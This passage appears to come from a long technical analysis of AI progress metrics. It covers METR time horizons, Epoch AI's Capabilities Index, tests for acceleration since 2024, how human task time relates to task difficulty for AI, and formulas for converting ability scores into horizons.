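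The bend that Nguyen and Fithian found could also explain why the horizon sped up less. From early 2023 to late 2024, frontier models crossed most of the band between 2 and 30 minutes, where each doubling of the horizon took little extra ability. Horizons would then have grown quickly while ability grew slowly, and their growth rate would have changed less when ability later sped up. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 doesn't fit this explanation, because it took 12 ECI points even though it lay largely inside the band.

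### Breaks, curves and reasoning models

Epoch AI's breakpoint study compared a broken line only with a straight one, so its results don't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. The 90% interval for the breakpoint covers 17 months, which is also too wide to show that the change was sudden. A gradual change could be an effect of the scale.

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight trend shapes, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each shape to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a harder test than fitting past data, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with daily values interpolated between record-setting models, so that several releases close together wouldn't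 look like faster progress.

It applied the test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

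This result helps explain why the estimated speed-up date, April 2024, is earlier than the first reasoning models. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, that September, after the ECI's entire interval for the breakpoint, so reasoning models can't have caused a speed-up that began within that interval. But the breakpoint study required its two lines to meet, so it couldn't represent a jump. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, the best-fitting pair of connected lines would place the breakpoint some months too early.

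Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies used more reinforcement learning, and they let models use more computing power on each answer.

Several accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* similarly fits four plausible trend shapes to TH1.1 with a Bayesian response model. All four described the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The two analyses support the claim that progress has been faster since 2024, but give little support to the claim that it keeps getting faster.

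### Early warnings and false alarms

Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their method would detect a new acceleration, such as one caused by AI systems taking over AI research. They used synthetic data, where they knew whether and when the pace had changed. The method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of runs on average.

With that many false alarms, a single alarm should change a forecaster's mind only modestly. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has just doubled, and that the method never misses a real doubling. In 100 such cases, the method would correctly raise the alarm in 20 and wrongly raise it in about 30 of the other 80. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore only about 40%.

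The false-alarm rate matters less for the April 2024 result than for claims about the last few months, because Epoch AI had 20 months of later data when it looked for the change.

### The pace in late 2026

Estimates of the horizon's doubling time have fallen since METR first published one. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's January 2026 estimates were shorter still. In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the trend with TH2, and horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information that Faisal relays.

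| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 (TH1) | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 (TH1) | 2024 | 6.1 months |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 (TH1) | 2025, up to August | 4.4 months |
| METR, January 2026 (TH1.1) | 2024 and 2025 | 4 months |
| METR, January 2026 (TH1.1) | 2025 only | 3 months |
| METR, November 2026 (TH2) | Recent frontier models | 3.6 months |

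The doubling times of seven months and four months come from different periods and different sets of tasks. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and that growth rates on TH1 and TH1.1 can't be compared over the whole period because it did not re-estimate models from before 2023. But ryan_greenblatt's figures show a clear fall in doubling time within TH1 alone. Errors in human task times are also unlikely to explain the fall, since ErnestScribbler found that allowing for them barely changed the doubling time.

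The differences among the recent estimates are too small to show a further speed-up. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a straight-line trend to the TH1.1 data and finds a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Its author considers that interval too narrow because the analysis treats human task times as exactly known.

Horizons at 80% reliability also give some reason to doubt the fastest estimates. In early 2026, a commenter on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* observed that 80% horizons had stagnated after GPT-4, climbed quickly until o3 and then returned to roughly their earlier slope. Claude Opus 4.6 had an exceptionally long 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon lay close to the line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Other commenters suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures. Nguyen and Fithian's work supports that suspicion, because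 the shared slope they favour requires both horizons to grow at the same rate.

Epoch AI puts the ECI's growth at about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 15.5 points a year it found after the breakpoint. The newest records imply a faster pace. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is fixed at 150, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, a rise of 24 points in 15 months, or 19 points a year.

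A slope between two record-setting models is a crude estimate, and this one is fragile. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the pace was about 15 points a year using Astra's September score and 17 to 18 using its November score, which came after Epoch AI changed its method. The apparent acceleration therefore depends on one new model and a three-point revision to another model's score. Time horizons don't confirm it, since a doubling time of 3.6 months falls between METR's two January estimates.

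By November 2026, neither measure showed the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted for 2026 or 2027, though it may still happen in 2027. The argument was that companies had made unusually fast gains by scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. Once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets, they would no longer be able to scale it up so quickly, and horizons would go back to doubling every seven months.

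### Shared causes of the speed-up

Both measures sped up in 2024, so a flaw that affects only one of them can't explain the speed-up in both. Mistakes in METR's timing of people could have distorted only the time horizon. Errors in combining benchmarks could have distorted only the ECI, as could companies' selective reporting, since METR runs its own tests for the time horizon.

Shared causes are harder to rule out, because both series follow much the same models from a few companies. Any two quantities that rise year after year will correlate strongly, whether or not they measure the same thing, so a high correlation across several years of models is weak evidence that they do. Shorter periods are a stricter test, and over those the two series agree only loosely.

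Lewis suspects that the two scales share a kink, which would make the acceleration an artefact even for the tasks that the models were tested on. This can be tested, because a kink would appear at a particular score, whereas a change in training methods happens at a particular time. If the ECI's scale is at fault, progress should also appear to speed up at the same scores among models developed with other training methods.

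Scores for OpenAI's models without built-in reasoning did rise faster over time. In Epoch AI's data, they rose 2.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 9 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. A kink just below 130 would produce this pattern, but so would better training data for every kind of model. GPT-4's score also has an interval 18 points wide, so the comparison is consistent with Lewis's suspicion but only weak evidence for it.

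WeirdML gives some further support to Lewis. Its index comes from one benchmark, so joining easy and hard tests could not have distorted it, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI's explanation is that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's set-up, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace.

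The other shared cause is training aimed at tasks that a computer can check. In that case the acceleration would be real but narrower than a general index implies. Epoch AI points out that its three accelerating measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where companies can apply reinforcement learning most easily. The mathematics index adds little independent support, since several of its tests also count towards the ECI. Naam attributes the problem to how benchmarks are scored. Benchmarks that a machine can mark as pass or fail tend to contain clear-cut tasks, so two of them can agree while both miss the messier parts of a job.

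Checkability can't be the whole explanation, because a computer can also check WeirdML's answers, and progress there didn't accelerate. What companies train for and how many attempts and tools a model gets also seem to matter.

Longer thinking could also have raised both measures. A reasoning model that uses far more computing power on each task may get a higher ECI and a longer horizon without being any better per unit of computing power. This is still progress for someone who only needs the task done, but it is weaker evidence that the underlying models are improving faster. The computing power used for each answer also can't keep multiplying indefinitely.

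A public trend on work that computers can't check would help to separate these explanations, but neither measure provides one. METR's November tests of judgement, reported by Newsroom America, begin to cover such work but don't show whether progress on it sped up in 2024. Evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes a further speed-up on Anthropic's own index, while Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing much slower growth on real research tasks than METR's trend would predict.

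## Whether human task time measures difficulty for AI

METR's curve uses human time as a proxy for difficulty, so ability converts cleanly into a time horizon only if tasks that take people longer are steadily harder for AI. Several researchers have tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from which AI models passed it. Across METR's whole range, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that it stays flat.

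### From difficulty to hours

Take the response model p = σ(α(C − D)), with ability C, difficulty D and slope α, and suppose that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time t, in minutes:

D = u + v log₂ t

Here u is the difficulty of a one-minute task, and v is the difficulty that each doubling of length adds. A model's 50% horizon h is the length at which difficulty equals ability, so C = u + v log₂ h. Rearranging gives

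log₂ h = (C − u) / v

and substituting for C and D in the response model gives

p = σ(αv(log₂ h − log₂ t))

This is METR's curve, with β = αv. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/v), whether the horizon starts at one minute or ten hours.

If difficulty is a nonlinear function of log task time, D = f(log₂ t), the horizon is still the task length at which difficulty equals ability. But an extra unit of ability adds more doublings to the horizon where f is shallow than where it is steep. METR's fit can't detect this nonlinearity because its formula assumes that difficulty is linear in log₂ t.

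### The straight line in BRIDGE

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated task difficulty separately from human time and then compared the two. They combined METR's 170 original tasks with tasks from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), Cybench (security puzzles) and GDPval (work from 44 occupations). They scored every result as a success or a failure, counting a METR task as a success if the AI model passed at least half of its attempts. Results were available for about half of the possible pairs of model and task.

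They then fitted an ability for each AI model and a difficulty and slope for each task, without using human times. A straight line fitted to the difficulties of METR's tasks against the logarithm of human time had an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a doubling of task length corresponded to about 0.85 units.

Liu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that if capability grows exponentially, ability on the response scale rises linearly, and so difficulty should rise linearly with log time. This assumes much of the conclusion, since horizons could grow exponentially without ability rising linearly. The fit to METR's tasks is better evidence for a linear relationship.

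BRIDGE also uses the line to predict human times for tasks outside METR's suite from AI results alone. Annotators had sorted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. BRIDGE's predictions rose from band to band and matched the bands better than a simple formula based on success rates. They also beat estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions.

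On Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and twice the time taken by the first person or team to solve the puzzle, but the R² was only 0.45. One or two large misses could account for the low R², because the sample was probably small. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists just 15 Cybench tasks in the BRIDGE results that it reuses. The check also excluded puzzles that no AI model had solved.

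The predictions for GDPval are harder to believe. BRIDGE predicts that most of its tasks take humans around 4 to 15 minutes, which seems short for work that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed to reflect their jobs. Gemini 3 Pro graded these tasks without access to an expert's answer. If its grades were too high, the tasks would look easier than they are, and BRIDGE would predict human times that are too short.

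### Six months, but from a lower level

Liu and colleagues estimated a trend by taking the best AI model in each two-month period and converting its ability into hours. The 50% horizon doubled about every six months, between METR's first estimate of seven months and its later estimate of four.

The levels agree less well. BRIDGE estimates a horizon of about two hours for Claude Opus 4.5, its top-ranked model as of late 2025, while METR's estimate on its original suite was nearly five hours. The newest AI model with METR results in BRIDGE was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had results only on SWE-bench Verified. The two-hour estimate therefore depends on linking one kind of software task to another through a few older models that attempted both.

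Liu and colleagues' trend is only partly independent of METR's, although they describe it as independent validation. They estimate the growth in ability from AI results on several benchmarks, but they convert ability into hours using METR's own tasks and human times.

In *Messier*, Krsteski and colleagues provide another check on the calculation. They assembled 923,158 evaluation records from 30 benchmarks and repeated BRIDGE's method on 158 tasks in METR's range. They found a slope of 0.80 between difficulty and the natural logarithm of human time, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.90. Since e^0.80 is 2.23, each unit of ability multiplies the horizon by 2.23, with an interval from about 2.0 to 2.5. BRIDGE's 2.26 and the 2.36 they give for METR both fall within this interval.

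Krsteski and colleagues call this an implementation check because the data overlap. It makes a coding error in BRIDGE less likely, but it doesn't test whether the same line would appear with new tasks or newly timed people. The slope is also uncertain on the existing data. If BRIDGE's slope had the same interval, its six-month doubling time could range from about 5.4 to 6.9 months.

A high R² also doesn't show that the relationship is linear everywhere. For example, tasks could be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, with difficulty rising steadily with log time except for a flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes. A straight line fitted to those tasks would still have an R² of about 0.95, because the flat stretch covers less than a quarter of the logarithmic range.

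### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, to look for bends. The curve could level off but not fall. They fitted it to results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1.

The simpler of the two versions changes only the shape of the line. The fuller one also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, allows for similarities between related tasks, and treats repeated runs of one AI model on one task as partly redundant. Both versions bend to follow the flat stretch, and elsewhere the relationship is close to linear.

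A hypothetical example shows how this affects time horizons. Suppose each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only a tenth of a unit, and the best AI model gains one unit of ability every four months.

| Rise in the true horizon | Doublings | Ability needed if the line is straight | Ability needed with the flat stretch | Time needed with the flat stretch |
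|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 minutes | 3.3 | 3.3 units | 0.3 units | 1.3 months |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 units | 3.3 units | 13 months |

A model that can do half of the 3-minute tasks is already close to doing half of the 30-minute ones, since those are hardly any harder for it. Raising its horizon further requires it to do tasks that do get harder as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian found this pattern in success rates too. Going from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon raised a model's chance of success much less than other jumps did, at every task length they examined.

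Their curves also predicted new results better than the straight line did. They hid whole families of related tasks, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Both versions of the curve were more accurate on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the straight and curved fits were almost the same.

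The cause of the flat stretch is unclear, but it may be a feature of METR's suite rather than of human time in general. *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results* (METR, 2026) notes that tasks differ in topic and messiness, so the results depend strongly on which kinds of task are common at a given length. Errors in timing people seem a less likely cause, because METR found no clear sign that human times are noisier at some lengths than at others.

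### How a bend can coexist with a good straight-line fit

The linear and curved results are compatible because they answer different questions. BRIDGE tested whether log human time and difficulty are strongly related across the whole range. Nguyen and Fithian tested the shape of that relationship within the range, and also find that log human time predicts difficulty well overall.

They also found that the bend has surprisingly little effect on METR's chart. The abilities from their fuller version, rescaled onto METR's axis, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Their own corrected horizons matched less closely. Their explanation is that an AI model's ability depends on its results on every task, so a local flat stretch hardly affects it. METR then converts that ability into minutes along a straight line.

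METR's published horizons therefore track ability well, even where they poorly estimate the length of task a model can do. For a few models in the flat stretch, the corrected horizon falls outside METR's 95% interval. The true horizon would have risen rapidly through that stretch, but METR's straight-line estimates rose in step with ability. This weakens the suggestion that the flat stretch made METR's trend speed up less than the ECI in 2024.

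The bend matters less for recent progress because frontier models moved past the flat part of the curve around the end of 2024. A straight line is a reasonable approximation from that point up to tasks that take humans about a day.

### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found little curvature in the relationship between human task time and average difficulty for AI, but individual tasks were scattered widely around it. A sizeable share of tasks were as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times as long.

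Scatter has little effect on a 50% horizon, because the unusually easy and unusually hard tasks roughly cancel out, but they don't cancel out at 80%. Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance on a typical task of a certain length, with a slope of 1. If half the tasks of that length are as hard as ones eight times longer, and half are as easy as ones eight times shorter, its chances are 17% on the hard tasks and 99% on the easy ones, for an average of only 58%.

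Moss concluded that METR had overstated 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, but Moss estimated 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task. METR staff replied that their curve already pools all tasks of a given length, so variation in their difficulty makes the curve shallower and lowers the 80% horizon. Moss accepted that METR's method doesn't assume a task of typical difficulty.

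A statistician who works with METR had built a similar response model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. They suspected that Moss's fit treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. So it isn't clear whether METR's 80% horizons are too long or too short, because that depends on how much of the scatter comes from errors in the estimated times.

Some of the scatter is real. If human time and overall ability determined the chance of success, and each attempt were independent, an AI model would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the actual figure was 83%. A given model usually either can or can't do a particular task, for reasons that the task's length doesn't capture.

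Short tasks aren't reliably easy for AI. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but strong AI models occasionally fail them, which makes the fitted curve shallower. METR tested the effect by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The resulting steeper curve lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved, and nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

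### Errors in the human times

The conversion into hours also depends on how accurately METR has timed people. METR compared repeated attempts at the same task and found that 80% of individual times were within about a factor of three of the task's true length. By the same calculation, 80% of averages over four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.7. When METR compared experts' estimates with actual times, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

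Random errors in task times can still bias the horizon. The longest recorded times are more often too high than too low, just as the top scorers in an exam include more lucky students than unlucky ones. This probably makes the strongest models' horizons too long.

METR can't remove the noise, so it simulated extra timing errors, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to a suite with no errors. For example, if doubling the noise multiplied a horizon by 1.43, removing the noise should divide it by 1.43, a reduction of 30%. METR's estimate for frontier models was about that size, although it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. In a cruder check, capping all task lengths at eight hours cut recent horizons by 10–15%.

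Time horizons also depend on what counts as human time. In its January note on their limitations, METR (2026) says that different conventions could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. A systematic error could move the horizons in that analysis by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times barely changed.

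A little algebra shows why doubling times are so much more robust than horizons. Let t be a task's true human time, and suppose METR records k × t^γ instead. The logarithm of every horizon then changes from log₂ h to

log₂ k + γ log₂ h

The constant k moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time changes only with γ, which describes an error that grows or shrinks with task length.

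The one bias ErnestScribbler could not test is that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make γ less than 1. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks but only half the true time for eight-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. Then γ is about 0.89, and a true doubling time of 4 months would appear as 4.5 months, so the error would hide only a modest part of the growth.

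*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* also found the trend to be robust in an earlier check. The contributor, a contractor, worried that some people had a financial incentive to exaggerate their times. After reproducing METR's main result, the contributor removed all tasks with estimated lengths, and the trend barely changed. One suggested reason was that METR's estimates had little bias. The other was that no AI model had passed most of these tasks because they were so hard, so errors in their lengths had little effect.

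If the second reason is right, the check is less reassuring now, because recent models pass very long tasks and most of those tasks have only estimated lengths. The growth rate up to early 2025 is better supported than any horizon of a day or more.

### Other work and longer tasks

The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI varies by type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in several software and reasoning fields, including science questions and competitive programming. In visual computer use, where AI models operate websites and desktop programs by sight, horizons were 40–100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. In the formula, this corresponds to a larger u and about the same v. A visual computer-use task is harder for AI than a programming task of the same length, but each doubling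 of task length adds about as much difficulty in both.

In some fields, human time barely predicts difficulty for AI. AI models could answer more than half of the questions about videos roughly an hour long, but METR doubts that a time horizon is an appropriate measure there. A likely reason is that a longer video takes a person more time to watch, but the question about it may still be simple. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The straight line found in METR's software tasks is therefore a doubtful basis for converting ability into hours for general work.

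The line may not continue for longer software tasks either. The longest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond that point, and a fit that assumes a straight line would not show another flat or steep stretch. A month after their analysis, Kinniment and colleagues published horizons from TH2, whose longer tasks extend into this range. If difficulty levels off there, horizons could grow from days to weeks with little gain in ability, but if it climbs more steeply, each doubling would require a larger gain than earlier ones did.

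## Converting an ability score into a time horizon

METR skips many releases. As of mid-2026, it had not published a time horizon for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. The ECI covers far more models, so analysts sometimes estimate the horizon of an untested or future model by converting an ability score.

### The fitted formula

Ho and colleagues wanted to make their abstract ability scores easier to interpret. They first considered expressing them in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", but few people could say which tasks a system two jumps ahead of today's models could do, so they also tried converting the scores into METR's time horizons.

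They took the models that had both an ability score and a horizon from METR's first task suite. They picked about 60% of them at random, fitted a straight line from ability to the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the other 40% to test it. The line was

ln h = 3.69C − 4.58

or, in minutes,

h = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The time horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is a model's ability on the original study's scale, on which WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, C is 1.60, so the exponent is 1.32 and the horizon is about 4 minutes. For GPT-5, C is 2.65, so the exponent is 5.20 and the horizon is 181 minutes, or about three hours.

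One extra unit of ability multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, which is 40. A doubling takes ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 units.

### Ability scores against single benchmarks

The formula had an R² of 0.85 on the held-out models. Ho and colleagues also tried to predict horizons from one benchmark at a time, after applying the inverse of the logistic curve to each percentage score. They left out 20 of their 38 benchmarks because each shared fewer than five models with METR's data. The median R² among the other 18 was 0.62, and the R² for GPQA Diamond was 0.75.

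FrontierMath did better than the ability score, with 0.97, but it had only about ten models in common with METR. A 60/40 split leaves six models to fit the line and four to test it, and four points can easily lie close to a line by luck. Six benchmarks in all beat the ability score, and none had more than 13 models. With 18 benchmarks tested, a few of the small samples will look excellent by chance.

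SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. This is surprising because METR's tasks are also mostly software. Similar subject matter doesn't guarantee a good conversion, though a small sample can also produce a very low R².

The 0.85 figure is based on a small sample. Ho and colleagues describe 13 models as around half the number available for the ability score, which implies around 26 models in total and about ten in the test group.

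An R² on a logarithmic scale is also a poor guide to how far a converted horizon is likely to be from the measured one. For models in the study, the next table compares the formula's results with METR's measurements on its first suite.

| Model | Ability (C) | Formula | METR's measurement | Measured ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min | 1.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 5 min | 6 min | 1.3 |
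| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 min | 19 min | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 min | 30 min | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min | 2.0 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 min | 39 min | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.47 | 93 min | 77 min | 0.8 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 91 min | 0.8 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 min | 110 min | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 137 min | 0.8 |

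The estimates are typically off by a factor of about 1.6. Some of these models were probably used to fit the line, so the error for a new model could well be larger.

The formula errs systematically, underestimating the time horizon of every Claude model and overestimating that of every OpenAI reasoning model. Part of the OpenAI gap comes from METR's lower reasoning-effort setting. The Claude gap is consistent with those models' strength in coding, which counts for more on METR's tasks than in a broad collection of benchmarks.

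### Doubling times from growth in ability

The formula also converts a rate of growth in ability into a doubling time for the horizon. Ho and colleagues found that frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year. Since 3.69 × 0.55 = 2.03, the horizon grows by a factor of e^2.03, or 7.6, each year. The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / 2.03, which is 4.1 months.

The main text of their paper gives around five months, but the calculation in a footnote gives about four. The footnote is right, given the formula. Five months would require growth of 0.45 units a year, which is the bottom of their 95% interval. The top of the interval, 0.67 units a year, gives 3.4 months.

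The average of 0.55 units a year also obscures the acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimated 0.35 units a year before the breakpoint and 0.69 after it, which convert to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. They cite doubling times of seven and four months from METR's work. The estimates match reasonably well, but partly because the conversion factor of 3.69 came from METR's horizons.

### How many ECI points make a doubling

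For the public index, Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At the pace since the 2024 breakpoint, 15.5 points a year, the time horizon would double 3.1 times a year, or once every 3.9 months. This is close to METR's figure of four months.

The rate is different when calculated from the two models that anchor the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and a horizon of 18.7 minutes, and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 137 minutes. The horizon grew 7.35-fold, or 2.88 doublings, over 20 points, so each doubling took about seven points. At 15.5 points a year, the horizon doubles every 5.4 months.

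The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are a poor basis for a conversion because they fall on opposite sides of the fitted line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's measured horizon is more than twice what the formula predicts and GPT-5's is a quarter lower than predicted, so a line drawn through the two is too shallow. GPT-5's ECI of 150 is also for high effort, while its horizon of 137 minutes is for medium effort. Five points per doubling would hold exactly if GPT-5 had a horizon of about five hours at high effort, or an ECI of about 144 at medium effort. METR's interval for GPT-5's horizon runs from 67 to 271 minutes, and that uncertainty alone allows anything from 5 to 11 points per doubling.

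Fitting a line to many models makes the estimate depend less on any two of them. Epoch AI's tables contain 16 models released in 2025 that have both an ECI score and a time horizon from METR's first suite. A least-squares line through them gives 4.7 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon.

| Basis | ECI points per doubling | Doubling time at 15.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of Ho and colleagues, rescaled | 4.5 | 3.5 months |
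| Line through the 16 models from 2025 | 4.7 | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI's rule of thumb | 5 | 3.9 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 | 5.2 | 4.0 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 6.9 | 5.4 months |

Five points per doubling is therefore a fair but imprecise summary of the data up to the end of 2025. A 95% interval for the slope of the 2025 line runs from 3.4 to 7.8.

### Models with the same score and different horizons

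Any formula that uses only the ECI gives the same horizon to two models with the same score, but the horizons METR measures for such models can differ a great deal. The brackets show the confidence intervals in Epoch AI's copy of METR's data.

| Model | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 137 minutes (67 to 271) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 289 minutes (109 to 1,225) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 122 minutes (56 to 254) |
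| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 39 minutes (19 to 70) |

Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same ECI score, but Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is three times as long, a difference of 1.7 doublings. At five ECI points per doubling, that difference corresponds to about eight points, or six months of progress at the frontier.

The intervals overlap within each pair, so chance could explain some of the differences. It probably doesn't explain most of the gap between Sonnet and Gemini, because both models attempted the same suite, and a lucky mix of tasks would tend to help both. ECI scores are also uncertain. The interval for Sonnet 4.5's score is almost six points wide, and the top of it converts to a horizon more than double that of the bottom.

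Across the 16 models from 2025, the line's R² is only 0.68, but its typical error is a factor of 1.5, about the same as in the earlier comparison. R² is lower because models from a single year span a narrower range of horizons, so errors of the same size make up more of the variation. If a conversion gives four hours, the measured horizon would fall between about 2.7 and 6 hours roughly two-thirds of the time. The conversion can therefore place a model in a rough range, but it can't show which of two leading models has the longer horizon. It works better for estimating a trend, because the errors of individual models partly cancel.

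### Forecasts and later measurements

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues projected ability scores forward from GPT-5's 2.65, using their trend of 0.55 units a year. Thirteen months at that pace adds 0.60 units, giving a score of 3.25, which the formula converts to a time horizon of about 27 hours for November 2026.

Cotra reached a similar figure without using ability scores. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent trend might be faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative.

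The work-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra on TH2, taken as 40 hours, is about 1.5 times as long as one central forecast and 1.7 times as long as the other. Errors of that size are modest for forecasts made most of a year ahead, especially since TH2 has different tasks from the suites the forecasts were based on. But the conversion did only about as well as extending METR's own trend, as expected of a formula whose slope comes from METR's data.

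Forecasts at 80% reliability are harder to compare. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical prediction. Most panellists expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Todd had predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and judged in late October that this seemed on track. Todd says these forecasts were guesses about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, often set halfway between the faster and slower trends. Their success therefore isn't evidence for the conversion from ability scores to time horizons.

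Todd has also extrapolated METR's horizons from ECI scores, according to Naam, whose own reconstruction of the method gives a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. Naam compares this with company figures at 80% success. As an 80% horizon, 26.7 hours looks far too long even for METR's kind of task, because a horizon of three hours in April that doubled every four months would reach six or seven hours by September. As a 50% horizon, it would be unremarkable. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes and doubling the horizon for every five ECI points gives 21 hours for GPT-6 Astra's September score.

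The formula needs a separate adjustment to give an 80% horizon, because an ability score contains no information about how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The adjustment has to take this information from METR's curves, which vary from model to model.

Some converted figures have been converted twice. When Epoch AI had no official ECI for Claude Mythos Preview, Naam estimated one from a score on Anthropic's internal version of the index, as a reader pointed out in a comment on another post by Todd. Converting that estimate into hours would add a second conversion error to the first. An error of three points in the estimated ECI would change the time horizon by half.

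### Why errors grow beyond the data

An error in the slope has little effect on the estimated horizons of the models used to fit the line, but it compounds with each point of ability beyond them. The next table starts from the middle of the 2025 data (an ECI of 144 and a horizon of 69 minutes) and applies the slope of the 2025 line and both ends of its 95% interval.

| ECI | 7.8 points per doubling | 4.7 points per doubling | 3.4 points per doubling |
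|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2 hours | 2.8 hours | 4 hours |
| 160 | 5 hours | 12 hours | 30 hours |
| 169 | 11 hours | 45 hours | 190 hours |

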